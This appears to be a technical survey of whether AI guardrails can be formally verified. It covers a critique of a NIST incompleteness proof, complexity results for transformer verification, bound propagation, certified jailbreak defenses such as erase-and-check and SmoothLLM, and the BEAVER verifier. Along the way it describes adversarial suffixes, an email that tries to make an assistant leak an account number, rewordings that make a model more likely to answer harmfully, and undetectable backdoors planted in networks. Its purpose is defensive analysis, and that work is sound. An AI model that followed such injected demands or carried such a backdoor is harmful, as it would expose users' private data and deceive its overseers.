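In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof by one of its senior scientists, Apostol Vassilev. He summarized it as showing that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". Guardrails here include filters on prompts and outputs, approval steps and restrictions on tools. If the result holds in that form, no verifier could truthfully certify a finite set of guardrails as robust against every adversarial prompt.

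Vassilev (2026) sets out the full proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapting Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that if a consistent set of axioms is rich enough for arithmetic and can be listed by an algorithm, some true statements cannot be proved from it. In Vassilev's version, a policy Π divides prompts into those it allows and those it blocks, and Γ is the set of blocked prompts. A checker C takes a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. The theorem is that for any checker there is a true statement T about Γ such that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p. Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

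Everything depends on which statement T the proof uses. It follows a version of Gödel's theorem by Gregory Chaitin, published in 1974. Choose a whole number n, and for each blocked prompt x let T(x) be the statement

"every program that outputs x is longer than n bits."

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Vassilev shows that Γ is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless text in front of it. So T(x) is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.

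A program can search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, starting with the shortest, and output the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T(x). Its length is a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ n bits to store n. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is 20,000, the program is about 10,015 bits long. If it ever output a prompt x, a program much shorter than 20,000 bits would have output x, so T(x) would be false even though the checker had accepted a proof of it. A correct checker accepts no proof of a false statement, so the search never ends. The checker therefore accepts no proof of T(x) for any x, even though infinitely many of these statements are true.

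This proof validly shows that some facts about blocked prompts are unprovable, but those facts are about how far a prompt can be compressed. A short program can output a prompt that repeats one word a million times, while probably no program much shorter than the prompt itself can output a million random characters. Compressibility in this sense has no bearing on whether a prompt is harmful or whether a filter will stop it. The proof also takes x from Γ, which Vassilev defines as the prompts that the policy blocks, so it never produces a prompt that gets through.

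The conclusion doesn't follow, because Vassilev's theorem applies even to a filter that refuses everything, which no prompt can evade. This filter consists of a single rule, and Γ contains every possible prompt. There are infinitely many blocked prompts that no short program outputs, and once n is large enough, no checker can prove that any particular prompt is one of them.

A filter like that is useless, but the same point holds for somewhat more useful designs. If a filter allows ten fixed requests, such as "What is on my calendar today?", and refuses all others, the theorem still applies, yet only those ten requests get through. Alternatively, the filter could let every prompt reach the model, with the mail software's check on recipients as the guardrail. If the software works correctly, no wording can make it send a message to an address outside the list. There is surely some conflict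 between usefulness and security, but Vassilev's proof can't establish one because usefulness isn't part of it.

Letting Γ contain all the truly harmful prompts, including those the filter misses, would not rescue the argument. The search program would then have to list the harmful prompts, and no known program can do that. Even if one could, T(x) would still be a statement about the length of programs. A theorem that no algorithm can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones without error would be more relevant. But the developer could still choose which errors to make, and a filter that refused some harmless prompts could in principle stop all the harmful ones.

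Real models accept prompts of limited length, so Vassilev also gives a finite version of the theorem. In this version Γ is finite, and every blocked prompt may be the output of some program of n bits or fewer. T(x) is then false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because no checker accepts a false statement, but the theorem promises a true statement that no checker can verify. Choosing n well below the length of the longest prompts avoids this case, and modern models accept inputs long enough to allow that. The repaired theorem would still concern compression.

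Vassilev also argues informally that policies contain finitely many rules, while language offers limitless ways to disguise a harmful request. This explains why filters that look for suspicious wording keep failing, as they did in the study by Nasr and colleagues. But it isn't a general argument against finite rules, because a single rule, such as "Refuse any message longer than fifty tokens", can cover infinitely many cases.

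NIST concludes from the proof that developers should keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and plan to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible even without the proof, because the record of broken defenses supports it.

### The cost of an exact answer

Since a model with bounded input is a finite function, a sound and complete verifier for it exists in principle. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies how much computation such a verifier needs. A transformer encoder reads a whole text and, in the paper's setting, outputs a single number, as a spam detector might. The satisfiability problem is to decide, for a given encoder T, whether T(w) = 1 for some text w. If the output 1 means "the property fails on this text", then the property holds for all texts exactly when no such w exists. Any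 verification task that generalizes this problem needs at least as much computation.

Their results use two classes from complexity theory, which measures how running time grows with the size of a problem's description. A problem is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. NEXPTIME is the corresponding class in which the check may take exponential time. A problem is NEXPTIME-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is also in NEXPTIME. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXPTIME-hard problem.

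| Encoder and input | Difficulty of satisfiability |
|---|---|
| Idealized arithmetic, texts of any length | undecidable |
| Precision growing with the logarithm of the text's length, texts of any length | undecidable |
| At most n tokens, with n written as n marks | NP-complete |
| At most n tokens, with n written in binary digits | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed-width arithmetic, texts of any length | decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

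The two results for bounded length concern the same task but measure its size differently. The number 1,000,000 has twenty digits in binary, but a prompt of that length contains a million tokens. Writing down a candidate prompt of that length therefore takes time exponential in the number of digits.

Sälzer and colleagues prove undecidability by constructing a transformer encoder for each tiling puzzle. A puzzle specifies a finite set of tile types, which types may be neighbors horizontally or vertically, and which must come first and last. No algorithm can decide for every puzzle whether the rules allow a finite arrangement in which each row is one tile longer than the row before. The arrangement is written as a text, row after row, and the encoder accepts a text only if it solves the puzzle. Attention, which combines information from different positions, lets the encoder compare each tile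 with the next one in its row and with the tile in the same column of the following row. Anyone who could decide whether this encoder accepts some text could therefore also decide whether the puzzle has a solution.

Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits, which makes the problem decidable. With so few distinct values, the encoder can retain only limited information about a very long text. Sälzer and colleagues show that if an encoder's position signals repeat periodically and it accepts a very long text, it also accepts a shorter version with some passages removed. A verifier therefore only has to check texts up to a certain length, but that length can be exponential in the size of the encoder.

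*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves a still higher complexity for a different idealized model, in which each position attends to exactly one other and may be restricted to those before or after it. The paper constructs small transformers that count up to 2^(2^N), where N measures the size of the construction, so the length of the shortest text that such a transformer accepts can be doubly exponential in N. Deciding whether a transformer in this model accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory. Under standard assumptions, that takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

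These results don't automatically apply to the models in use. Sälzer and colleagues rely in their hardness proofs on hardmax attention, which ignores every position except those with the highest score. They say it is unclear whether the results also hold for softmax attention, which real models use. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), few works address transformer verification, and general positive results on decidability have yet to be explored. Sälzer and colleagues also stress that their theorems do not rule out incomplete methods, which include the practical verifiers that compute bounds for many inputs at once.

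### Why the worst case doesn't settle a particular model

For the email assistant, the obvious complete method is to try every email up to some length. Suppose the model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens and an attacker may write only twenty of them, about as many as in a short sentence. The number of possible emails of that length is

128,000^20 ≈ 1.4 × 10^102.

A computer that checked 10^18 twenty-token emails every second would need about 10^66 times the present age of the universe to check them all, so faster hardware would make no practical difference. Gumbau Mezquita gives chess, with roughly 10^44 positions, as an example of a finite problem that nobody can solve by exhaustive search, and there are far more twenty-token emails than chess positions.

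A large number of inputs doesn't by itself make a proof difficult, though. For example, a toy model might look up a score for the token at each of the twenty positions, add up the scores, and obey the email if the total is above 10. A verifier can find the highest total any email can reach by picking the highest-scoring token at each position separately. That takes 20 × 128,000 = 2.56 million lookups, which a laptop can do in well under a second. If the highest total is 9.7, the verifier has proved that the model obeys none of the 10^102 emails, without running it on any of them.

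Hardness theorems are compatible with this because they concern the worst case in a class. They use constructed transformers that solve tiling puzzles to show that no efficient method can give the right answer for every transformer. They leave open whether a given trained model is more like those constructions or more like the toy. A real language model is much harder to analyze than a sum of twenty scores because its layers combine tokens in complicated ways. How much harder depends on the weights and the property, and complexity theory doesn't determine this for one fixed model. A developer can also choose an architecture or a specification that makes the proof easier.

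This is less reassuring if an adversary chose the weights, since an adversary can deliberately look for hard cases. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of network can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the finished network will detect. A sound, efficient verifier must refuse to certify a backdoored network. Since it can't tell that network from a clean one of the same kind, it must also refuse nearly all the clean ones, unless the supplier provides further evidence, such as a proof or a trustworthy record of the training.

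## Proving bounds over a set of inputs

The toy model with twenty token scores was easy to verify because the highest total comes from adding the highest scores. Verifiers for real networks extend that idea to layers that combine values in more complicated ways. They use bound propagation, which starts with a range of inputs and computes, layer by layer, ranges guaranteed to contain the network's values. If every value in the final output range is acceptable, the network has the property being verified for every input in the starting range.

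### A network with three neurons

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(−x₂), output = h₁ + h₂ − h₃.

ReLU is a common nonlinear operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose a network that uses ReLU always outputs the larger of its two inputs, x₁ and x₂. If x₁ is between 0 and 2 and x₂ is between −1 and 1, the output can't exceed 2. To prove that it never exceeds 2.5, a verifier has to derive a bound from the network's weights.

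The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each number:

- x₁ − x₂ is in [−1, 3], so h₁ is in [0, 3].
- x₂ and −x₂ are both in [−1, 1], so h₂ and h₃ are in [0, 1].
- The output is therefore in [0 + 0 − 1, 3 + 1 − 0] = [−1, 4].

This range is sound because it contains every possible output, but it is too wide to prove the property. The value 4 would require both h₁ = 3, which happens only when x₂ = −1, and h₂ = 1, which happens only when x₂ = 1. Interval arithmetic does not track that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x₂. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes interval arithmetic, can badly overestimate ranges, though it often works well in practice.

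The overestimate grows with depth because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. For example, a layer might turn two numbers (a, b), each in [−1, 1], into (a + b, a − b). Two such layers in a row give exactly (2a, 2b), so the true range of each output is [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4], which is twice as wide. Each further pair of layers doubles that factor, so after 24 layers the computed range is 4,096 times as wide as the true range.

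Better verifiers keep a formula in the inputs for each value instead of just two numbers. If t can be anywhere from a negative number l to a positive number u, then ReLU(t) lies below the line u(t − l)/(u − l). It also lies above the line αt, for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, h₁ is at most ¾(x₁ − x₂ + 1), h₂ is at most ½(x₂ + 1), and h₃ is at least −αx₂. Together these give

output ≤ ¾x₁ + (α − ¼)x₂ + 5/4.

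Most of the dependence on x₂ now cancels. With α = 0 the upper bound is 3, and with α = ¼ it is 2.75. CROWN, a widely used method, propagates lines like these through the whole network, and its extension α-CROWN searches for the best slopes.

The bound is still above 2.5, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases, a technique called branch-and-bound. If x₂ ≤ 0, then x₁ − x₂ can't be negative, all three ReLUs become linear, and the output simplifies to x₁, which is at most 2. If x₂ ≥ 0, the same kind of lines give an upper bound of (2x₁ + x₂ + 2)/3, which is at most 2.33. Both bounds are below 2.5, which proves the property. Splitting again on whether x₁ is larger than x₂ would give the exact maximum of 2.

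With enough splits, branch-and-bound can settle such a question exactly for any ReLU network, because the network is linear once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed. But each ReLU can double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90, so a verifier has to choose its splits well and may still run out of time.

### Multiplying two uncertain values

In an attention layer, a language model computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key, for every token. To score a pair of tokens, it multiplies one token's query by the other's key, entry by entry, and adds the products. The softmax operation then turns the scores into weights that determine how much each token contributes.

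Outside attention, the network mostly multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights, which linear formulas handle exactly. Attention multiplies two values that both depend on the input. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that this product, not the softmax, makes attention NP-hard to certify.

Suppose one entry q of a query is in [1, 2], one entry k of a key is in [−1, 3], and the verifier needs an upper bound on z = qk. Since q − 1 and 3 − k are never negative, neither is their product. The same is true of 2 − q and k + 1. Multiplying these out gives two bounds:

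qk ≤ 3q + k − 3

qk ≤ −q + 2k + 2

Each right-hand side describes a plane that lies on or above the surface z = qk. At q = 2 and k = 1, the planes give 4 and 2, and the true value is 2. At q = 1 and k = 1, they give 1 and 3, and the true value is 1, so which plane gives the tighter bound depends on the input. The plane 3q + k − 3 exceeds qk by exactly (q − 1)(3 − k), which reaches a maximum of 4, the width of q's range times the width of k's. Doubling both widths would quadruple this maximum error.

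A verifier could keep both planes and always use the lower one, but the number of combinations would grow exponentially through the network. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) avoids this with a method called BuFFeT, which uses a single plane, a weighted average of the two. Weighting them equally gives q + 1.5k − 0.5, which is too high by 1 at both of the points above. The paper compares BuFFeT with an earlier method that always uses the plane 3q + k − 3. One version of BuFFeT chooses between the two original planes by a simple rule. The other tunes the mixture for each product, as training tunes a network's weights, and stops once the bounds prove the property.

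Liu and colleagues tested ten transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative. Eight had one to six layers and a hidden size of 512, meaning that 512 numbers represent each token. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model. Each transformer had 140 tasks, for a total of 1,400. In each task, one word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word, could move anywhere within a certain radius. The verifier looked for the largest radius at which it could prove that the classification stayed the same.

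The gains were small on one-layer models, but on six-layer models the tuned version certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method's, and on TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times as large. The tuned version took 33.5 to 96.9 times as long, averaging 974 seconds instead of 11 for the six-layer model on one of the two datasets. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also interpolates between earlier bounds and finds that the advantage grows with depth. This makes sense if most of the looseness in the bounds builds up from layer to layer.

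When a verifier fails to prove a property, the developer usually can't tell whether the bound is too loose or the model is vulnerable. Ataei addresses this with a method that limits how loose its bound can be. For small perturbations, halving the radius cuts the possible error to about a quarter. Attention layers are made up of parallel units called heads. On the heads of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, the method's bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than CROWN's. The method certifies each of the model's 144 heads separately, not the whole model.

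### What verifiers can handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compares thirteen verifiers on 3,618 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit, and the verifier has to prove the property or find a counterexample. The organizers ran every verifier on rented servers of equal cost. Ten of the thirteen used one A10G graphics processor with 24 GB of memory, far less than a developer needs to train a large language model.

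The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, in second place, settled 3,108. Two developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

These are good results, but the networks are small or have few inputs that vary. The table shows the largest network, a large one with few inputs, and the benchmarks closest to language models.

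| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Size of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16 | classifying images | 138 million | about 150,000 numbers |
| cGAN | generating images | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 numbers |
| ViT | classifying images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 numbers |
| safeNLP | classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 numbers |

The ViT transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced the usual normalization step with one that is easier to verify. In each problem, every color value of an image may change by at most 1/255. Some cGAN networks also contain transformers, but only five of their inputs vary, so a verifier can split the input range many times.

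In safeNLP, the competition's text benchmark, a separate language model converts each sentence into numbers. The verifier analyzes only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input, not the language model.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), a study of jailbreak defenses, used open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The largest is about 250 times the size of VGGNet-16 and 460,000 times the size of the larger ViT network. Leading commercial models are probably much bigger, though their developers rarely publish parameter counts.

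Researchers have also applied verification to transformers outside the competition. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports verifying next-token predictions for the whole GPT-2 small model (124 million parameters), but only for very small perturbations. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) worked with models of up to about two billion parameters, but analyzed individual layers because their verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model".

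Memory is one obstacle, because standard bound propagation has to fit its matrices on a single processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) splits the matrices across several processors, with techniques that developers already use to train large models. More hardware would let verifiers process larger networks, but it would not by itself make the bounds tight.

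### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most verification algorithms assume that a network computes with exact real numbers, but computers round. In 64-bit floating point, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order in which the hardware adds the terms. If a network's exact output is just below a limit, its computed output may be above it. Language models usually use fewer than 64 bits per number, so their rounding errors are larger.

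Earlier rounds of the competition accepted counterexamples that violated the stated conditions by no more than a small tolerance. One verifier could therefore prove a property while another disproved it with an input just outside the permitted range, and both answers would count as correct.

In 2026 the organizers required the input to be exactly within the range and ran the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output broke the property only after allowing for an error of up to 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but its answer could not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline answers still depend on how a particular machine runs the network.

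A verifier can include rounding errors in its bounds, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor, but many proofs leave them out. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), for example, proves properties of a version of its network that uses exact fractions. It also checks that version against 32-bit execution, but this does not prove that all hardware gives identical results. A developer who relies on such a proof needs a safety margin larger than the rounding error, or a separate guarantee about the hardware and software that run the model.

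Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and an unfinished tool called Agate did so 955 times. Another entrant, SobolBox, can report that a property holds after only searching for violations, a method its developer acknowledges is unsound. The organizers eventually want to require verifiers to output proofs that others can check.

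### Certificates for a few changed words

A different approach gives guarantees without analyzing the weights. It runs a model or filter on many altered copies of a prompt and combines the results, so that a small change by an attacker has a provably limited effect on the outcome. These methods became prominent in 2023 as defenses against jailbreaks that add a string of gibberish to a harmful request.

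Kumar and colleagues introduced erase-and-check in 2023. The method uses a filter that detects harmful requests and assumes that the attacker adds at most d tokens to the end. It runs the filter on the full prompt, then removes up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each removal. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of those versions must be the original request without the attacker's addition, so no suffix of up to d tokens can lower the detection rate below the filter's rate on plain harmful requests.

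Pratap and colleagues report that the two original filters had certified accuracies of 92% and 99%, each averaged over a collection of harmful requests. The proof covers every possible suffix, but only for requests that the filter catches when no suffix is added.

Erase-and-check also requires knowing roughly where the added text is. With a suffix of up to 20 tokens, it runs the filter 21 times. If the attacker can scatter 20 tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt, there are about 5 × 10^20 ways to choose which tokens to erase. Erasing more tokens also increases the risk that some shortened version of a harmless prompt looks harmful.

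SmoothLLM, also from 2023, applies randomized smoothing, a method that adds random changes to an input and takes a majority vote. It changes random characters in each of N copies of the prompt, gets a response to each copy, and follows the majority. If each copy independently has a probability p of not producing a jailbreak, the probability that a majority are safe is

Σ C(N, t) pᵗ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2, rounded up, to N,

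where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With p = 80% and N = 11, this is 98.8%.

The difficult part is finding p for an attack that nobody has seen. The formal version of the certificate, restated in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), assumes that the attacker's suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that changing k or more of its characters always makes the attack fail. Optimized gibberish is often fragile in this way, but attackers can use other kinds of suffixes. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this condition with a probabilistic one, which allows an attack to sometimes survive k changes. This is more realistic, but it still requires an estimate of how often future attacks will survive such changes.

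Newer methods limit how many tokens the attacker may change instead of assuming that the attack is fragile. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, keep the fixed part of a prompt intact and randomly remove tokens from the part that an attacker may have altered. The basic calculation is simple. If the attacker changed r of n tokens and the software keeps a random s of them, the chance that a copy contains none of the attacker's tokens is

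C(n − r, s) / C(n, s).

For example, if the software keeps 20 of 100 tokens in each copy and an attacker has changed three of the 100, about 51% of the copies contain none of the changed tokens. On Llama-3, the method reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% while preserving 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. These are test results, and the certificate covers only changes to at most a stated number of tokens. *CertMoE* (2026) extends smoothing certificates to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

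Pratap and colleagues tested older defenses, including SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, on jailbreaks written in ordinary language and found that these attacks don't meet the conditions of the defenses' proofs. The proofs are still correct, but they don't apply to an attack whose harmful content runs through the whole prompt.

### When the attacker writes the whole email

The certificates for sentiment classifiers and edited prompts start from a known text and cover limited changes to it. An attacker who wants the email assistant to reveal the account number doesn't have to start from a text the developer has certified. In the random-removal example, an attacker who wrote all 100 tokens would have r = 100, and every copy would contain the attacker's text.

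Certifying a large number of ordinary emails would not solve this. There are about 10^102 possible emails of just twenty tokens, and each certificate covers only a small region around one of them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a region in embedding space may contain few meaningful words, so a large certified radius can cover very few real messages.

Ladner and Althoff define more useful regions, using the smallest convex set that contains the embeddings of all a word's synonyms. With five options for each of twenty words, one region would cover about 95 trillion sentences. But these sentences are all meant to have roughly the same meaning, so a region built from a request to meet on Thursday isn't designed to include a demand for an account number.

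Robustness would also be the wrong property to certify for the assistant. It means that the output stays the same when the input changes slightly, but replacing "Thursday" with "Friday" should change the reply. Real models also violate robustness where it would be desirable. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases. No verifier could soundly certify those cases, however tight its bounds. The assistant needs a different property, such as never revealing the account number, that holds for every email, not just those near a known one.

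A verifier could in principle start with a range that includes every email, as in the toy model with twenty scores. In a transformer, the queries and keys would then vary widely, and the error of a plane bounding their product grows with the width of both ranges. The output ranges would probably be too wide to rule anything out. Ataei also proves that once attention scores can vary by more than a certain amount, no efficient method can approximate the worst case for every attention head, unless P = NP.

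*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that practical verification needs a structured set of inputs instead of all texts up to some length. A developer could create such a set by having strangers fill in a form. If the form offers five days and sixteen half-hour slots per day, there are 80 possible requests, and the developer can check the model's next-token probabilities for each. But the assistant would then no longer read ordinary email from strangers.

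Even for a single prompt, checking the next token doesn't show what the whole response will say. BEAVER, a verifier for language models, bounds the probability that a response to a given prompt satisfies a property.

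## Bounding every response to one prompt

A verifier can also fix the prompt and cover every response the model might give to it. For the email assistant, the prompt might contain the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email demanding the account number. Because the software picks tokens at random, the assistant can reply politely on one run and leak the account number on the next, even with the same prompt.

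Proving that a leak can never happen is usually impossible. Language models use softmax to turn their final scores into probabilities, and in exact arithmetic softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, the model could produce any response. It is more useful to ask how likely the unacceptable responses are in total. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier of the same name that computes guaranteed bounds on this total probability.

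### A tree of possible responses

The possible responses form a tree. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds one token. A response is complete when the model outputs a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a sequence s, made up of tokens t₁ to tₙ, is

μ(s) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

An oracle, which can be any deterministic program, labels each complete response acceptable or unacceptable. BEAVER bounds P, the sum of μ(s) over all acceptable responses.

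BEAVER stores the part of the tree it has explored in a structure called a token trie. The ends of the explored branches form the frontier, which contains acceptable responses, unacceptable responses and unresolved sequences. At any point,

lower bound on P = total probability of the acceptable responses found so far

upper bound on P = lower bound + total probability of the unresolved sequences.

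At each step, BEAVER takes the most likely unresolved sequence. If it is a complete response, the oracle checks it. Otherwise, BEAVER runs the model on it once to get the probability of every possible next token, and adds all the continuations to the frontier.

Suppose the assistant's model has a vocabulary of only a few words, and the account number is a single token. A reply is acceptable if it does not contain the number.

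| Step | Result | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the empty response | "Yes" 0.70, "Account" 0.20, "Sorry" 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Expand "Yes" | "Yes" as a complete reply 0.56, "Yes, account" 0.14 | 0 | 1 |
| Judge the complete reply "Yes" | acceptable | 0.56 | 1 |
| Expand "Account" | "Account" plus the number 0.18, "Account withheld" 0.02 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Judge "Account" plus the number | unacceptable | 0.56 | 0.82 |

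After three runs of the model, the chance of a leak is between 18% and 44%. The three unresolved sequences, "Yes, account", "Sorry" and "Account withheld", account for the 26-point gap. The last step judges a reply before it is finished, a shortcut BEAVER can use when no later text could undo a violation. In the paper's toy example, this shortcut saves three of eight runs and lowers the upper bound from 0.91 to 0.83.

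BEAVER stops when no unresolved sequence has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when it reaches its limit on runs. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one sequence per run can reach the tolerance in fewer runs. But the tolerance applies to each sequence separately, so the combined probability of many unlikely sequences can still be large. When BEAVER checked code written by Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, the average gap between the bounds was 39% at a tolerance of 1%. Lowering the tolerance to 0.01% reduced the gap to 15%, but raised the average number of runs per prompt from 219 to 6,126.

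A real vocabulary has too many tokens for BEAVER to store every continuation, so it drops the least likely continuations. It adds their probability to the upper bound, which keeps the bounds sound.

### Results on three safety tasks

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each of the three tasks had 300 prompts, which combined an ordinary benchmark request with an adversarial system prompt pressing the model to comply. In the toxicity task, the model finished a sentence and the Detoxify classifier evaluated the result. In the code task, the model continued a C or C++ program and pattern-matching rules checked for insecure code. In the privacy task, the model supplied an email address, which was unacceptable if it appeared on a list of 3,294 addresses from the Enron email archive. The team limited responses to 32 tokens in the first two tasks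 and 16 in the third.

They called a prompt risky if the upper bound on P was below 90%, meaning that more than 10% of the probability was on unacceptable responses. A prompt was safe if the lower bound was at least 90%, and open otherwise. The table adds up the results for all five models, giving 1,500 verdicts per task.

| Task | Risky | Safe | Open | Risky verdicts compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
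| Toxicity | 969 | 218 | 313 | 7.6 times as many |
| Insecure code | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1.2 times as many |
| Private addresses | 768 | 641 | 91 | about the same |

The baseline is a verifier that draws complete responses at random and has the same maximum budget. Each draw uses runs on a whole response, and drawing the same response again adds no information. The 7.6 times advantage over this baseline applies only to toxicity.

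Across the three tasks, BEAVER certified 1,073 of 4,500 cases as safe, or 24%, and reached no verdict on another 24%. Two Qwen3 models accounted for 216 of the 218 safe verdicts on toxicity. Proving a prompt risky is easier, because the verifier only has to find unacceptable responses with a total probability above 10%. To prove it safe, the verifier has to find acceptable responses that add up to at least 90%, and a model can word a harmless answer in many ways. In a separate experiment, a reasoning model decided to refuse a toxic request in 301 of its chains of reasoning. BEAVER certified the answer that followed as safe in only one of those cases, because the probability was spread over many phrasings of the refusal.

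Even a safe prompt may produce an unacceptable response up to 10% of the time, which is a high rate when an attacker can send the same email repeatedly.

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on the toxicity and code tasks. The largest model it was run on has about 500 times as many parameters as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. BEAVER can handle models of this size because it runs them on particular sequences instead of computing ranges for their internal values.

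The team had randomly selected the 300 prompts from larger collections, so it could also draw conclusions about those collections. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in the privacy collection are risky for every model. The minimum is 27% for code, while for toxicity it ranges from 14% to 90% depending on the model. The paper's introduction gives 42% for all three tasks, but its results support that figure only for privacy. These statistical guarantees cover only contexts that the team generated from templates, and real attackers may write very different ones.

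### A proof that runs the model

BEAVER is a hard case for the definition of static verification because it runs the model, on average 538 times per prompt for toxicity and 1,139 times for code. Testing also runs the model but covers only the responses that come up, whereas BEAVER's bounds cover every possible response, including those it never generates. In the toy tree, for example, the bounds hold however the model would continue after "Sorry".

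BEAVER therefore reasonably counts as static verification over the set of responses to one prompt. The random-sampling verifier in the comparison also gives sound bounds, because it adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct responses it draws. Both results are proofs because the verifiers count all unexplored probability as unresolved. However, BEAVER covers only one input, just as a single test does.

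The proof also depends on the probabilities the model computes, which can vary slightly between runs. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the same verification, three to six of the 300 verdicts changed.

The verdicts also depend on the software sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities. Many applications favor more likely tokens, which changes P. If the software always picks the most likely token, only one response is possible, so no prompt can remain open. With this setting, Qwen3-4B's results on the code task changed from 103 risky, 53 safe and 144 open to 85 risky and 215 safe.

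### Other prompts and mistaken oracles

The attacker chooses the email, and every new email makes a new prompt. A certificate for one wording may not hold for another, even if the two mean the same thing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them better at eliciting harmful answers. For the question "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?", they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would give a harmful answer about once in a million attempts. For "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?", the estimate was 19%. Guarantees over sets of inputs address this problem, but the verifiers that provide them cannot yet handle models of this size.

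BEAVER's bounds are also only as good as the oracle's judgments, and, as with injection resistance, no exact test captures everything people mean by harm. The privacy oracle looks for exact addresses, so it would accept one written as "name at aol dot com". Detoxify gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for calling it toxic. In an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, raising this threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for one model from 243 to 201. Both results are sound, but they concern different properties.

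Long responses are also hard to bound because the number of likely sequences grows with length. Thirty-two tokens is enough for a line of code but not for most emails. For reasoning models, the team sampled chains of reasoning and bounded only the short answer that followed each one, so the guarantee did not cover chains they had not sampled.

### Bounding harm from below

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches the same kind of tree but looks specifically for harmful responses. It first averages the model's internal values over 64 harmful sample responses and over 64 harmless ones, and uses the difference between the two averages as a direction associated with harm. The search favors likely sequences whose internal values point in that direction, and it adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds.

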